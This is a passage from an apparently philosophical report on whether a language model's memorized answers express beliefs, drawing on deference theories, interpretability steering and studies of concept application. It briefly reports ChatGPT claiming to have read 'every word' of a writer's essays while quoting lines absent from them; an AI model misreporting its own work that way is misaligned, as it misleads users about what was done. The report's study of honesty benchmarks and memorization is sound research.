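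Premise 2 has to allow for poor understanding. Greenberg (2007), in *Incomplete Understanding, Deference, and the Content of Thought*, reports that Burge has convinced most philosophers that people can think with concepts they have not mastered. In Burge's example, a patient believes they have arthritis in the thigh, unaware that arthritis affects only joints. But the patient can also wonder whether the arthritis is getting worse or ask a doctor to treat it, so they can use the concept well beyond one sentence. The example therefore refutes the claim that believers must master their concepts, but it does not refute premise 2. People who have picked up a technical term from an expert and can do almost nothing with it are a more serious problem for the premise, if relying on the expert is enough to give them the concept.

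There is also a gap between the premises and the conclusion. An output can be evidence of belief without displaying everything that belief requires, as long as it is more likely from a believer than from a non-believer. The strength of the evidence is the ratio

P(output | belief) / P(output | no belief).

If the model has certainly stored the string and will output it regardless, both probabilities are 1 and the output is no evidence at all. Usually a tester isn't certain. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the model has stored the correct letter, whether or not it believes p. If it has not, a believer answers correctly 95% of the time and a non-believer guesses correctly 25% of the time. The ratio is then

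(0.5 + 0.5 × 0.95) / (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.25) = 0.975 / 0.625 = 1.56.

Without the risk of memorization, the likelihood ratio would be 0.95 / 0.25 = 3.8. A correct "B" that may or may not have been memorized is therefore still some evidence of belief, but much weaker than it looks.

The calculation treats memorization and belief as independent, which may be wrong. A developer who collects enough web pages to include many copies of the question has probably also collected many pages about mercury. Evidence that a model has memorized the answer could therefore also be evidence that it believes p. The conclusion should be narrower. If a model has stored a string and would output it whether or not it believes p, the output gives the tester no additional evidence of belief.

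### Concepts that an answer does not use

Premise 3 is about an output, and a model that produces a memorized string may have acquired the relevant concepts from the rest of its training. Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, bring together evidence that models do acquire something like concepts. They take understanding to be a grasp of connections and distinguish three levels of it:

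- Conceptual understanding connects different descriptions of the same thing.
- State-of-the-world understanding connects concepts to form facts, such as that Michael Jordan is a basketball player.
- Principled understanding connects many facts through a general rule, as when a network stops relying on memorized sums and learns a method of addition.

At the first level, the evidence concerns features, which are patterns of internal activity that correspond to things or properties. On the leading hypothesis, each feature is a direction in the space of possible activity. If a layer's units have activity a₁, a₂ and so on, and the numbers d₁, d₂ and so on mark the direction, the feature's strength is

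a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + ….

Several features can be strong at once. A description of the Matterhorn, for example, may activate features for tallness, symmetry and peaks. The same feature can also contribute to many combinations, which is the sort of reuse that the Generality Constraint requires. But such reuse isn't enough for a thought, because features for mercury, tin, liquid and solid could all be active without settling which metal is liquid.

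Beckmann and Queloz's main example is a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge that Templeton and colleagues (2024) found in Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet. The feature became active for descriptions such as "the colored bridge in SF", for mentions of the bridge in several languages and for pictures of it. Its activity reached its highest levels only when the input involved that bridge, so it was not just a feature for bridges or landmarks.

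The researchers then set the feature to ten times its normal maximum. When asked about its physical form, the model ordinarily explained that it had none, but now it answered that it was the Golden Gate Bridge. Beckmann and Queloz conclude that the feature helps cause the model's output and that the model has a functional counterpart of a concept.

This evidence goes well beyond Brandom's wand, since the feature affects what the model writes. Still, an inferentialist would want more specific effects, because claiming to be a bridge does not follow from thinking about one. The evidence would be more convincing if activating the feature led the model to conclude that the object in question is in California and that cars can cross it. There is also some doubt about the method. The researchers found the feature with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that separates overlapping patterns of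 activity. Beckmann and Queloz acknowledge a continuing debate about whether such networks find the features a model really uses.

Beckmann and Queloz's account allows for memorized answers, because models also store training text word for word and use shallow statistical shortcuts alongside more sophisticated mechanisms. They therefore recommend asking which mechanisms perform a given task, instead of whether language models in general understand. A model might have a rich concept of mercury from thousands of pages about thermometers, mining and poisoning, and still output "B" through a stored link that doesn't use that concept.

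In principle, researchers could check this by replacing a model's mercury feature with its tin feature while it processes the question. If the model still outputs "B", that answer is no evidence of how well the model understands mercury, though the model may still have the concept.

### Correct definitions and failed applications

A whole definition seems to be much better evidence of understanding than a one-letter answer, and *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) tests whether it is. In one example, GPT-4o correctly explained the ABAB rhyme scheme, failed to produce a rhyme when it had to use the scheme, and then correctly judged that its own words did not rhyme.

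The study treats each way of understanding a concept as a function f, which assigns 1 to the definitions and examples that are valid on that understanding and 0 to the rest. The correct function, f\*, assigns 1 to exactly the valid ones. A keystone is a small set of test items that people get right only if their f is f\*. Someone who thinks a haiku has lines of five, eight and five syllables will define it wrongly and write faulty haikus, so a few questions can reveal the mistake. A model has "potemkin understanding" if it gets the keystone right but its f differs from f\* on other items. If models have potemkin understanding, exams designed for people are poor tests of them, because those exams rely on people misunderstanding things in a limited number of ways.

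Mancoridis and colleagues used definitions as keystones. They asked seven models to define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, and judged 94.2% of the definitions correct. They then gave the models three kinds of task that involved applying the concepts they had defined correctly:

| Task | Overall failure rate | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decide whether something is an example of the concept | 0.55 | 0.47 (DeepSeek-R1) | 0.66 (Qwen2-VL) |
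| Produce an example that meets certain conditions | 0.40 | 0.23 (Claude 3.5) | 0.62 (Qwen2-VL) |
| Change something so that it becomes, or stops being, an example | 0.40 | 0.29 (Claude 3.5) | 0.52 (DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2-VL) |

For the first row, the researchers doubled the error rate so that guessing, which would be right half the time, would score 1. A score of 0.55 therefore means that about 28% of the classifications were wrong.

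Mancoridis and colleagues also asked models to produce an example or a non-example of a concept and then, in a separate query, to judge what they had produced. On a scale where 0 is perfect agreement and 1 is chance, GPT-4o scored 0.64 and Claude 3.5 scored 0.61, but DeepSeek-R1 scored 0.04 and OpenAI's o3-mini 0.03. The researchers conclude that the models' failures reflect incoherent concepts as well as incorrect ones. DeepSeek-R1 does not fit this explanation well, since its answers were almost always consistent and it still failed to apply concepts about as often as the other models.

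In a further test, models wrote and answered new questions related to MMLU questions they had already answered correctly, and then graded the answers. The average failure rate was 0.62 on the doubled scale, or about 31% of judgements. The researchers call this a lower bound because a model may accept its own wrong answers. But it is a lower bound on errors of any kind, including arithmetic slips by a model that understood the concept.

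The comparison with people is the weakest part of the study. The researchers gave examples of errors they thought nobody who understood the concept would make, but they did not test a group of people. Plenty of people can define iambic pentameter and then write lines that do not scan. Rhymes and syllables may be especially hard for models, which process text as tokens rather than sounds, though this would not explain errors in game theory. The models are also old, so their failure rates are a poor guide to those of current models.

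Newman's child is a problem for using a definition as the keystone. The child can give the botanical classification of lucern perfectly without understanding it, so even a person who gives a correct definition may not grasp the concept. Mancoridis and colleagues recognize this problem and give the example of a student who can state the quadratic formula but has not yet applied it. When they required models to make some correct classifications as well as give a definition, the models' performance on further questions improved only modestly.

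For premise 3, the results suggest that even a complete and correct sentence may show little about whether a model can use the concepts in it. But about 72% of the classifications were correct, when guessing would have produced 50%, so the models do not seem to have been merely reciting. They probably grasped many of these concepts better than Newman's parroting child would, but less well than someone who can use them reliably.

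## Borrowed words, and believing that a sentence is true

People often talk about things they could not define or recognize. They do this through deference, which means using a word with the meaning it has for people who understand it better. If deference is enough to give someone a concept, a model might need almost no understanding of mercury to believe that mercury is liquid at room temperature.

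### Elms and arthritis

In *The Meaning of "Meaning"* (1975), the philosopher Hilary Putnam admits to being unable to tell an elm from a beech. Putnam has the same idea of both, roughly a common tree that sheds its leaves, yet Putnam's word "elm" applies to elms and not to beeches. Putnam then imagines a distant planet where English speakers have swapped the two words. An exact double of Putnam there has the same thoughts and dispositions, but the double's word "elm" applies to beeches. So what is in a speaker's head does not determine which trees the word applies to.

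Putnam explains this by a "division of linguistic labor". Many people wear or sell gold rings, but only a few can test whether a ring is really gold, and the others rely on those few when they use the word. Putnam compares words like "gold" to a steamship, which takes several people to operate, rather than a hammer, which one person can use.

Burge (1979), in *Individualism and the mental*, makes a similar case for beliefs, using the patient who thinks they have arthritis in the thigh. Burge imagines the patient with the same bodily history, sensations and words, but in a community where doctors and dictionaries also apply "arthritis" to ailments outside the joints. There the word does not mean arthritis, so the patient has no beliefs about arthritis. Burge concludes that the patient believes different things in the two situations, although the situations differ only in how other people use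 a word. Michael McKinsey denies that the case shows this. A critic could say, for example, that in both situations the patient believes the same thing, that the ailment people call "arthritis" has spread to the thigh.

These examples strongly suggest that belief requires little understanding. Putnam presumably believes that elms are trees, and people who know elms determine what that belief is about. A language model likewise picked up the word "mercury" from text by people who know mercury. If Putnam can have beliefs about elms despite his ignorance of them, it is not obvious why a model's ignorance of mercury should prevent it from believing that mercury is liquid.

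But both speakers can already do a lot with their words. Burge's patient also knows that there are several kinds of arthritis, and gives up the mistaken belief when the doctor corrects it. Putnam sets a minimum level of competence for acquiring a word. Someone who points to a snowball and asks "Is that a tiger?" has not acquired the word "tiger", even if other people's usage still determines which animals it applies to. He says this minimum depends on the culture and the topic. English speakers have to be able to tell tigers from leopards, but not elms from beeches.

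### A speaker with no idea what the word means

In *Deferential Concepts*, Recanati (2000) considers a harder version of Burge's case. A doctor tells a woman "You have arthritis", and she tells her husband "I have arthritis". She has no idea what arthritis is. Does she believe that she has it?

The philosopher Keith Donnellan suggested that she believes only that she has an ailment called "arthritis". Her sentence means in English that she has arthritis, but on his view her belief is partly about a word. The two propositions are different, because if people used the word "arthritis" for flu, a woman with flu would have an ailment called "arthritis" without having arthritis.

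Moya and Grimaltos (2013) reach a similar conclusion about names in *Proper Beliefs and Quasi-Beliefs*. Someone hears a respected professor say "Molly Malone is extremely brilliant", trusts the professor and repeats the sentence without knowing who Molly Malone is. On their view, this person properly believes that exactly one woman called "Molly Malone" is extremely brilliant, whereas a colleague who knows her believes something about that particular woman. Moya and Grimaltos therefore reject the unqualified principle that anyone who sincerely accepts a sentence believes what it says. Their "quasi-beliefs" are not the same as Chalmers's.

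On Donnellan's reading, if a model stored the sentence "Mercury is liquid at room temperature" and understood every word except "mercury", it could believe at most that something called "mercury" is liquid at room temperature. This report calls that a belief about the string, or at least about a word in it.

However, if Donnellan is right, the woman and her doctor believe different propositions, which is a problem because they seem to agree that she has arthritis. Recanati sees some truth in Donnellan's suggestion but rejects it, because he thinks the woman and her doctor share one belief and think of the disease in different ways.

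### Accepting what one does not understand

Newman had already found a way for a child to accept a sentence they could otherwise only repeat like a parrot. The child cannot assent to "Lucern is medicago sativa", but can assent to "That lucern is medicago sativa is true." Newman's rule about predicates allows this because the predicate is now just "is true", and the difficult botanical terms are all in the subject.

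Newman's other example is a line of Shakespeare, "The quality of mercy is not strained". A mother teaches it to her child, who is too young to understand it, and says that it has a beautiful meaning. The child can trust her and accept that the line is true without accepting what it says. The child also assents to the mother's truthfulness, and Newman thinks this assent has much more life in it than the others, because the child understands and loves her. To assent indirectly, the child needs some idea of truth, a particular sentence to regard as true, and usually someone to trust, but no knowledge of botany or literature.

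*Intuitive and reflective beliefs* (Sperber, 1997) gives a psychological account of such cases. Sperber supposes that the mind has a "data-base" of intuitive beliefs, which it treats as facts and uses freely in reasoning. People can also represent what others say or think, so the data-base can contain representations of the form V(R), where R is a claim and V is a context that gives reason to accept R. Someone who believes V(R) has a reflective belief in R.

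For example, a railway employee tells a traveller that the last Sunday train to Oxford leaves at 11:45 (R). The traveller stores V(R), that the employee, who can be trusted on such matters, said that the train leaves at 11:45. The traveller can easily store R on its own, as a plain fact about the train, and might remember it months later after forgetting the employee.

Lisa, a schoolgirl, cannot do the same with her teacher's statement that there are millions of suns in the universe. She has always understood "Sun" as the name of a single object, so she does not yet have the concept she would need to store the teacher's claim by itself. She can instead store the claim that the teacher said there are millions of "suns", and that what the teacher said is true, whatever the teacher means by "suns". Sperber still says that Lisa believes there are millions of suns, because she is willing to say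 so and agrees when others do. She also understands part of the claim, since she concludes that there are many suns. Sperber contrasts this with repeating a Latin formula without understanding any of it.

Sperber also explains why a label such as "true" cannot turn a stored sentence into a belief. Suppose a mind stored Bel(P), where P is a proposition and "Bel" marks it as believed. A person could imagine or doubt Bel(P), so the label would work only if they also believed Bel(P). Adding another label, as in Bel(Bel(P)), would repeat the problem. Something in the mind has to treat a representation as fact. Similarly, a model may have stored the sentence "The correct answer is B" just as it stored "B", and the extra words alone do not make it a belief about the answer.

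### Deferential concepts

Recanati thinks that people who do not understand a word can still have a concept borrowed from someone who does. He writes this deferential concept as R_x(s), where s is a word or other public symbol and x is a person or community that uses it competently. The R works somewhat like quotation marks, but the thinker is thinking about whatever s stands for when x uses it.

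To explain this, Recanati distinguishes the content of a concept from its character, which is a rule for finding its content in a given context. The word "I" has the rule "whoever is speaking", so its content is the woman when she speaks and the doctor when the doctor speaks. For R_x(s), the rule is "whatever x means by s". In the arthritis case, it works as follows:

1. The symbol s is "arthritis", and the context supplies the doctor as x.
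2. The woman's concept is therefore R_doctor("arthritis"), with the rule "whatever the doctor means by 'arthritis'".
3. The doctor means arthritis, the inflammation of joints, so this is also the content of the woman's concept.
4. Her thought "I have R_doctor('arthritis')" is therefore true exactly when she has arthritis.

She and the doctor believe the same proposition but think of it differently, as they do when the doctor says "you" and she says "I" about the same person. The word appears only in the rule that leads her to the disease, so her belief is about the disease, not the word, as Donnellan supposed.

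Recanati disagrees with Sperber on two points. Sperber thinks a half-understood claim has no complete meaning for the thinker, whereas Recanati thinks the expert's understanding gives it a definite one. He also sees no need for a second kind of belief. In his view, the woman has an ordinary belief, and only the concept in it is unusual.

Sperber's and Recanati's accounts differ when there is no expert. The philosopher Andrew Woodfield imagines a sect whose members believe that Jesus Christ and John Lennon are "alpha-enlightened", though nobody, including the guru, understands the term. Members who trust the guru could have a reflective belief in Sperber's sense. On Recanati's account, R_guru("alpha-enlightened") has a rule but no content, so the members have no definite proposition to believe. This follows from his Groundedness Thesis, according to which a deferential use is grounded only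 if someone at the end of the chain uses the expression without deferring.

Woodfield objects that deference need not end anywhere. Scientists studying a disease together may each defer to the others about different aspects of it, and any of them may later defer to someone with new evidence. Recanati replies that this is a different kind of deference. Someone who can recognize water may defer to chemists about its hidden nature, while someone who cannot tell elms from beeches defers even about which trees to call elms. Only the second kind has to end with someone who can apply the word.

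Another of Woodfield's examples shows that it matters whom a speaker defers to. Thuns (2020), in *Semantic Deference and Groundedness*, describes Alf, who learns the word "synecdoche" from a teacher and says that Cicero's prose is full of synecdoches. A linguist disagrees, and Alf accepts the correction. But the teacher had confused synecdoches with metonymies, a broader class of figures of speech. If Alf's word meant whatever the teacher meant by it, Alf was talking about metonymies and the linguist had not contradicted him. Thuns finds it more natural to say that Alf relied on the teacher for evidence about Cicero and on the whole community of experts for the word's meaning.

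Even experts can disagree about words such as "justice" and "democracy". Thuns argues that the Groundedness Thesis would then require deference to an ideal future community that has settled the matter, and rejects the thesis because this is too much to accept. Whether the thesis is true matters little for the mercury example, because many people can recognize mercury and a thinker can borrow the word from them.

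Woodfield also pointed out that people come to understand words gradually, whereas a word either is or is not in mental quotation marks. In response, Recanati revised the account. On the revised account, when someone acquires a public word, the word itself becomes a deferential concept in their thinking, and they can gradually connect it with other concepts, such as the ability to recognize what the word refers to.

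This makes concepts very easy to acquire, but having a concept can still require being able to use it beyond one fixed sentence. A pupil who has just heard the word "synecdoche" can already ask whether Cicero's prose is full of synecdoches and what that means, and so can use the borrowed concept in new thoughts, much as the Generality Constraint requires. Recanati's account applies to words that people use in thinking, so it doesn't imply that a system has a borrowed concept whenever it stores a word.

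### Whether "B" could be a borrowed answer

A letter could also be a borrowed symbol. Suppose a pupil did not see last year's option list but learned from a reliable friend that the answer to the question about the liquid metal was B. The pupil could think that the right answer is whatever the question writer meant by "B". In Recanati's notation, the concept is R_writer("B"), and its content is mercury, because the writer listed mercury as option B. On a generous reading, the pupil then believes that mercury is liquid at room temperature, with no idea that the metal is mercury. Donnellan would presumably say that the pupil believes only that the metal labelled "B" is liquid.

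Recanati's account makes it more plausible that the stored letter expresses a belief, but the pupil's thought involves much more than a letter. The pupil thinks of a question writer, of a list, and of "B" as a label on that list. If someone explains that this year's options are in a new order, the pupil will realize that "B" may no longer be right. A model that has only stored "B" with the question's text will still output "B" after the same explanation. It does not connect the letter with any writer or list, so nothing supplies an x for R_x("B").

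The model might at least believe that the accepted answer to this question is "B". This belief requires no opinion about metals, but it requires some representation of what makes an answer accepted, such as an answer key, a teacher or the people who set the test. If the belief is based on such a source, the model must output "B" because the source gives "B", and its confidence should fall if it learns that the source is unreliable.

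To illustrate the last requirement, suppose a thinker's only information about the answer is the key, which says "B". If the key is right for 97% of questions, the thinker should give "B" a probability of 0.97 and each of the other three letters 0.01. If the thinker learns that someone filled in the key at random, it should give each of the four letters 0.25. A model that has stored only the pairing might give "B" 0.99 in both cases.

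| What the tester does | Model with only a stored pairing | Model that believes "B" is the accepted answer |
|---|---|---|
| Reveals that the key was filled in at random | It still outputs "B", if it still recognizes the question | It becomes much less confident in "B" |
| Asks which letter the key gives | It may have no answer, since the request differs from the stored text | It answers "B" |
| Shuffles the options and points this out | It still outputs "B", if it still recognizes the question | It treats "B" as the answer to the old version |

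Such tests need controls. Adding a sentence about a faulty key also changes the prompt, and a stored pairing may fail just because the text is different. The tester could compare the sentence's effect with that of an irrelevant sentence of the same length, such as one about the colour of the paper the key is printed on. It would also be better to use a question that the model can't answer from other information, or one with a wrong answer in the key, because a model that has its own information about mercury may rightly keep choosing mercury after learning that the key is worthless.

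Language models may represent how reliable a source is, because doing so should help them predict what comes next. A careful textbook continues differently from a forum post full of mistakes. But predicting what a source will say is different from relying on it for the truth. A model could become very good at continuing texts by people who think the earth is flat without treating any of their claims as true.

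Looking inside the model may not settle the matter either. Researchers could easily mistake a representation of which answers are in the key for a representation of truth, as they could with Herrmann and Levinstein's example, a representation of what most Westerners believe. To distinguish the key from truth, they would need cases where the key is wrong, and would have to check how the model uses each representation.

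*A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) calls for more sustained experiments on whether models can meet the conditions for deferring to human speakers. One could train a model on facts from two invented reference works, one usually right and one usually wrong, and then add new claims from each. If the model relied more on the new claims from the better work, and stopped doing so when it learned that someone had switched the covers, this would be good evidence that it represents the reliability of its sources. It would not show that any particular answer of "B" depends on that representation.

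People can keep a belief after forgetting its source. Most people who believe that sparrows are birds cannot remember who told them, and Sperber counts this as an intuitive belief because they can use it in reasoning without its source. But a bare "B" cannot be a reflective belief without a source to support it, and the model cannot reason from it without the option list. Storing a bare pairing therefore does not amount even to believing that "B" is the accepted answer.

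A model that did believe the key gives "B" would be lying about the key if it told a user that the key gives "C" while relying on its information that the key gives "B". It could do this without having any opinion about mercury.

### Whether a model's words refer

Unlike a stored letter, a stored sentence is made of words that already have a public meaning. Mandelkern and Linzen (2023), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, argue that this may be enough for a model's words to refer to things in the world. Language models receive only text, but that text is linked to the world through the people who wrote it. People who encountered mercury wrote about it, others learned the word from them, and their writing ended up in the training data.

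The argument draws on externalism, the view that factors outside a speaker's mind help determine what the speaker's words refer to. *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* reports an example from Mandelkern and Linzen in which Lucy picks up the name of the mathematician Peano from other people. She has never had direct contact with Peano, and her only belief about him is false, but she can still use the name to refer to him. By analogy, a model would not need to know what mercury is to refer to it. *Making AI Intelligible* (2024) also applies externalism to AI. On the view it sets out, an utterance of "Paris" is about Paris because of the name's history, regardless of how the symbol fits into a network's calculations.

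*The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025) objects that this does not follow from externalism alone. According to Saul Kripke, one of externalism's founders, a person who picks up a name must intend to use it with the same reference as the person they got it from. Lucy can intend to refer to whomever other people call "Peano". Whether a language model can have such an intention is controversial. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* adds that Putnam similarly requires speakers to intend to use words such as "water" for the same kind of stuff as others do.

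Some externalists reject this requirement. Cappelen and Deutsch, in *Reference Without Deference*, argue that speakers can share content without deferring to anyone, and that the demand for deference is left over from the theories that externalism was supposed to replace. Schroeter and Schroeter (2016), in *Semantic Deference versus Semantic Coordination*, explain how the community affects a speaker's meaning without relying on criteria for deferring to others. They hold that causal and historical relations partly determine which concept a thinker has. If such views are right, the objection about intentions is much weaker, though Putnam's minimum standard for acquiring a word would remain. A large current model can describe the difference between tigers and leopards, so it should easily meet that standard for many words, but a model that could only recite one sentence about mercury would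 not.

The letter "B" has no general history of being used to refer to mercury. At most, its use in one question could connect it with the metal, and that depends on whether the model connects the letter with the original list.

Even if Mandelkern and Linzen are right and "mercury" refers to mercury whenever a model outputs it, reference doesn't determine whether the model is expressing a belief. The word refers to the same metal in "Is mercury liquid at room temperature?", in "Suppose mercury were solid" and in a story about a frozen mercury lake, but only some of these uses could express a belief that mercury is liquid. Words in library books refer too, and nobody concludes that the library believes what is written in them. *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* raises this comparison in its title.

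A model's training data may also contain both "Mercury is liquid at room temperature" and "Mercury is solid at room temperature", the second perhaps as a wrong answer in a quiz. Both sentences have a history that leads back to mercury. If that history were enough for belief, a model that had memorized both would believe both that mercury is liquid and that it is solid, even if it always treated mercury as a liquid in its other answers.

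## When an output expresses a belief and when it is only recited

A model may believe that mercury is liquid at room temperature and still output "B" for a reason that has nothing to do with this belief. For an output to express a belief, it is therefore not enough that the two match. An output expresses the belief that p, where p is any proposition, if it meets three conditions:

1. Encoding: the output encodes p in its context.
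2. Belief: the speaker, whether a person or a model, believes p.
3. Explanation: the speaker produces the output because of that belief.

### How an output can fall short

People sometimes speak because of a belief but use words that mean something else. *Expression, Thought and Language* gives the example of Archie Bunker, who says "We need a few laughs to break up the monogamy." He says this because he believes that they need a few laughs to break up the monotony, but his sentence doesn't encode that belief. A model can make a similar mistake on a multiple-choice question. Suppose the question asks which metal is liquid, and option A is zinc. If the model chooses mercury because it believes that mercury is liquid, but outputs "A" because it is bad at matching letters to options, its output encodes the proposition that zinc is liquid.

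An actor who cries "The castle is burning!" on stage utters a sentence that encodes a proposition, but the actor does not believe it. Similarly, a model that has stored only the letter "B" gives an answer that encodes a proposition about mercury, but the model has no belief about mercury. The explanation condition also fails in both cases, because there is no belief to produce the output.

The explanation condition can also fail by itself. A churchgoer may believe a creed but recite it one Sunday only because everyone else is reciting it. Similarly, a model may believe that mercury is liquid but output "B" only because it has stored that letter with the question.

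Philosophers disagree about whether model outputs can meet even the encoding condition. *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* argues that words have literal meaning only if the speaker has certain intentions, which language models lack. If so, no model output expresses a belief, however the model produced it. Stone and Stojnić (2026), in *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language*, reply that the conventions of a language are enough to give an output its ordinary meaning, without any mind or intention behind it.

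In one of their examples, the writer Amanda Guinzburg asked ChatGPT to assess some of her essays. ChatGPT output that it was reading "every word" and quoted lines that were not in the essays. Anyone who calls these outputs false assumes that they mean something. That assumption seems right, and it makes the encoding condition easy to meet, so the other two conditions have to distinguish expression from recitation.

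### When the answer bypasses the belief

A model might warn users that spilled mercury will run into cracks in the floor, explain how old thermometers work, and disagree with anyone who says that mercury is solid in a warm room. Such a model very probably believes that mercury is liquid at room temperature. But suppose it answers the exam question with "B" through a stored link between the question's text and the letter. The answer is true and agrees with that belief but does not express it.

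Tests of honesty would not detect an answer that bypasses a model's belief, because such an answer does not conflict with the belief. Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The MASK Benchmark*, look only for statements that conflict with what the model believes. To identify a belief, they ask the model about the proposition three times without pressure to lie, add two indirect questions if the proposition has a yes-or-no answer, and require consistent replies.

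The answer would also count as sincere on the standard philosophical account. According to *Straight talk* (Eriksson, 2009), most philosophers hold that an assertion is sincere if and only if the speaker has the belief that the assertion functions to express. This account sets no condition on what caused the speaker to make the assertion.

Whether an answer came from a belief or was memorized still matters for predicting what the model will output later. Suppose further training led the model to believe that mercury is solid at room temperature. An answer that came from its earlier belief would change, but a memorized "B" might not. The memorized answer would then contradict the model's new belief, even though the model's honesty had not changed.

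Researchers could test where an answer comes from by suppressing the mechanism that recalls the memorized answer and asking the question again. They would first have to locate that mechanism, as Yan and colleagues tried to do in Qwen2.5-Math-7B. If the model no longer outputs "B" but still answers other lettered questions and still treats mercury as a liquid, then the mechanism was necessary for this answer. The other lettered questions serve as a control because the intervention might also damage the model's ability to match options with letters.

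If the model still outputs "B" while the route is suppressed, something else is enough to produce the letter. It may be the belief or another memory, such as the word "mercury" stored with the question. Shuffling the options and rewording the question with the route still suppressed would help to distinguish these. But even if the belief produces the new answer, it may not have produced the old one, just as a backup generator that starts during a power cut was not supplying the house beforehand.

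Researchers could also change the belief directly. *Chatting with Bots* (Williams and Bayne, 2024) describes experiments in which Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark found directions in the internal activity of two Llama models that tracked whether statements were true. Shifting the activity along these directions made the models treat false statements as true and true ones as false. If a similar shift made a model treat mercury as solid in other conversations but left its "B" unchanged, the belief was not necessary for that answer.

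A stored link and a belief may also both contribute. Suppose that only "A" and "B" have any real chance, and that the stored link adds m to the log-odds of "B" (the logarithm of its probability divided by that of "A"), while the belief adds b. The probability of "B" is then

1 / (1 + exp(−(m + b))).

With m = 4 and b = 1, the probability of "B" is 0.993. It falls to 0.73 without the stored link and to 0.98 without the belief. "B" remains the more probable letter in both cases, so a tester who looked only at the letter would miss that the output depends mostly on the stored link. Contributions in a real network need not simply add together, but the example shows how a belief could explain an output to a greater or lesser degree.

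Questions with a wrong answer key would provide further evidence, because a model may have memorized the key's letter while believing that another is correct. If it usually outputs the memorized letter on these questions, memorized letters probably also determine many of its answers when the key is right. This would be evidence about the questions as a group, but it would not show whether the answer to any particular question was recited.

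### Speaking from habit

The explanation condition may seem too strict. Most adults asked for the capital of France say "Paris" without reasoning or looking anything up. If their answer expresses a belief, why doesn't an equally automatic "B"?

An automatic answer can still express a belief. Unnsteinsson (2023) argues in *How to Express Implicit Attitudes* that implicit or unconscious states can determine what speakers express and whether they are sincere. A belief could therefore explain a remark even if the speaker never consciously thinks of that belief.

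Whether a recited answer expresses a belief may depend on whether expression requires an intention. According to Davis (2009), in *Expression*, to express a mental state is, roughly, to indicate that it is occurring. Eriksson explains that Davis also requires an intention. Taking an overcoat from the closet may indicate that someone thinks it is raining, but it expresses that belief only if the person does it in order to indicate the belief. This requirement would exclude many habitual answers, since someone who says "Paris" without thinking hardly intends to indicate anything about their own mind. Eriksson doubts that assertion requires such an intention, because the conventions of a language may make a sentence indicate a belief whatever the speaker intends.

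Mitchell Green's theory fits the explanation condition better. Green holds that someone expresses a state of mind only if they are in that state and their behaviour both signals and shows it. Signalling can be involuntary, as when someone can't help making a disgusted face at the smell of rotten eggs. To show a state, the behaviour must make it evident in some way. If a happy person smiles only because a photographer asks everyone to, the smile does not show their happiness, because they would have smiled even if they had been miserable. For the same reason, a stored "B" does not show a belief about mercury.

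"Paris" is different because a belief can control a habit without triggering it each time. Someone who has lived in one place for twenty years gives their address without thinking. After moving, they may give the old address by mistake a few times, but they notice and soon stop. Their belief about where they lived had kept the habit in place. "Paris" works the same way, because people would eventually stop giving that answer if France moved its capital to Lyon. The explanation condition should therefore count a belief as explaining an output if the belief controls the habit behind it. A bare stored "B" fails even this more generous condition, because it would stay the same if the model came to believe that mercury was solid.

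This difference applies to both people and models. A child who chants "seven eights are fifty-six" may only be reciting, and a model may answer a question about France with "Paris" by a quick route and still express a belief. Ren and colleagues point out that a model that believes Paris is the capital will also direct a traveller to Paris if asked the way to the capital. If retraining the model to treat Lyon as the capital changed both the directions and the quick answer, that would be good evidence that one belief controls both. If only the directions changed, the quick answer would have been a recitation.

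### Whether models assert anything

Asserting something usually involves presenting it as true and taking some responsibility for it. Williams and Bayne give several reasons to think chatbots can do this. Part of a chatbot's function seems to be to inform people, and chatbots can switch between stating facts, asking questions and telling stories. Unlike a thermometer or a recorded message, they also defend and explain their outputs, and withdraw them when someone shows that they are wrong.

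A model's defence of its answer is weaker evidence of belief when the answer may be memorized. A model that has output a memorized "B" can still use information it has learned about metals to write a good explanation of why mercury is correct. The explanation shows that the model can defend the claim, but not that this information produced the answer.

Williams and Bayne also discuss four objections. Assertion may require understanding one's words, being capable of beliefs and intentions, keeping track of what listeners think, and being subject to the norms that govern assertion. In *AI assertion*, Butlin and Viebahn (2025) develop the objection about norms, arguing that a system can assert only if its outputs have the function of describing things and the agents it interacts with can sanction it. Models that have had only pretraining do not meet the first requirement. Models further trained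 to give correct answers may meet it, but Butlin and Viebahn argue that users still cannot sanction them.

As Williams and Bayne explain the argument, a speaker can be sanctioned only if listeners keep track of its credibility, it is sensitive to this, and losing credibility is bad for it. Butlin and Viebahn imagine a thermometer with a button for reporting wrong readings, which cleans and recalibrates itself after enough reports. It responds to its loss of credibility, but the loss isn't bad for it, because it has no interests. They see little reason to think that current chatbots have interests either.

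One way to avoid attributing assertions to models is to treat them as speaking for someone else, like a child whose father sends her to a shop to ask for flour. Williams and Bayne object that a typical chatbot reply has no one in the father's role. A memorized answer letter fits this proposal slightly better than most outputs because a person wrote the answer key, but that person did not send the model to answer on their behalf.

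Others suggest that users play make-believe when they treat a chatbot as a speaker, just as children do when they treat a cardboard box as a fire engine. Williams and Bayne reply that this view makes chatbots too similar to calculators, which can also be props in such a game.

They prefer to call chatbots "proto-asserters", whose statements have only some of the features of assertion or have them only partly. They compare chatbots to a toddler who answers "zoo!" when asked about the day, which is not quite an assertion but is more than a noise. This graded view explains why the arguments on both sides seem persuasive, without settling whether models have full beliefs. It leaves open who should answer for a chatbot's false statements. *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps* also rejects the idea that chatbots speak for others, and concludes that either chatbots do not speak at all or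 people need a broader notion of responsibility.

Even if a model is a proto-asserter, not all of its outputs are proto-assertions. A toddler who can answer a question with "zoo!" can also sing a nursery rhyme without telling anyone anything, and a model may output a memorized answer in much the same way.

### Libraries and librarians

*Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* considers the view that models, like libraries and printing presses, only pass on what people have written and have no beliefs of their own. Lederman and Mahowald call this view bibliotechnism. It implies that a model's words have only derivative meaning, inherited from human writing. For example, if a photocopier accidentally copies a page of a biography, the name "Shakespeare" on the copy still refers to the poet.

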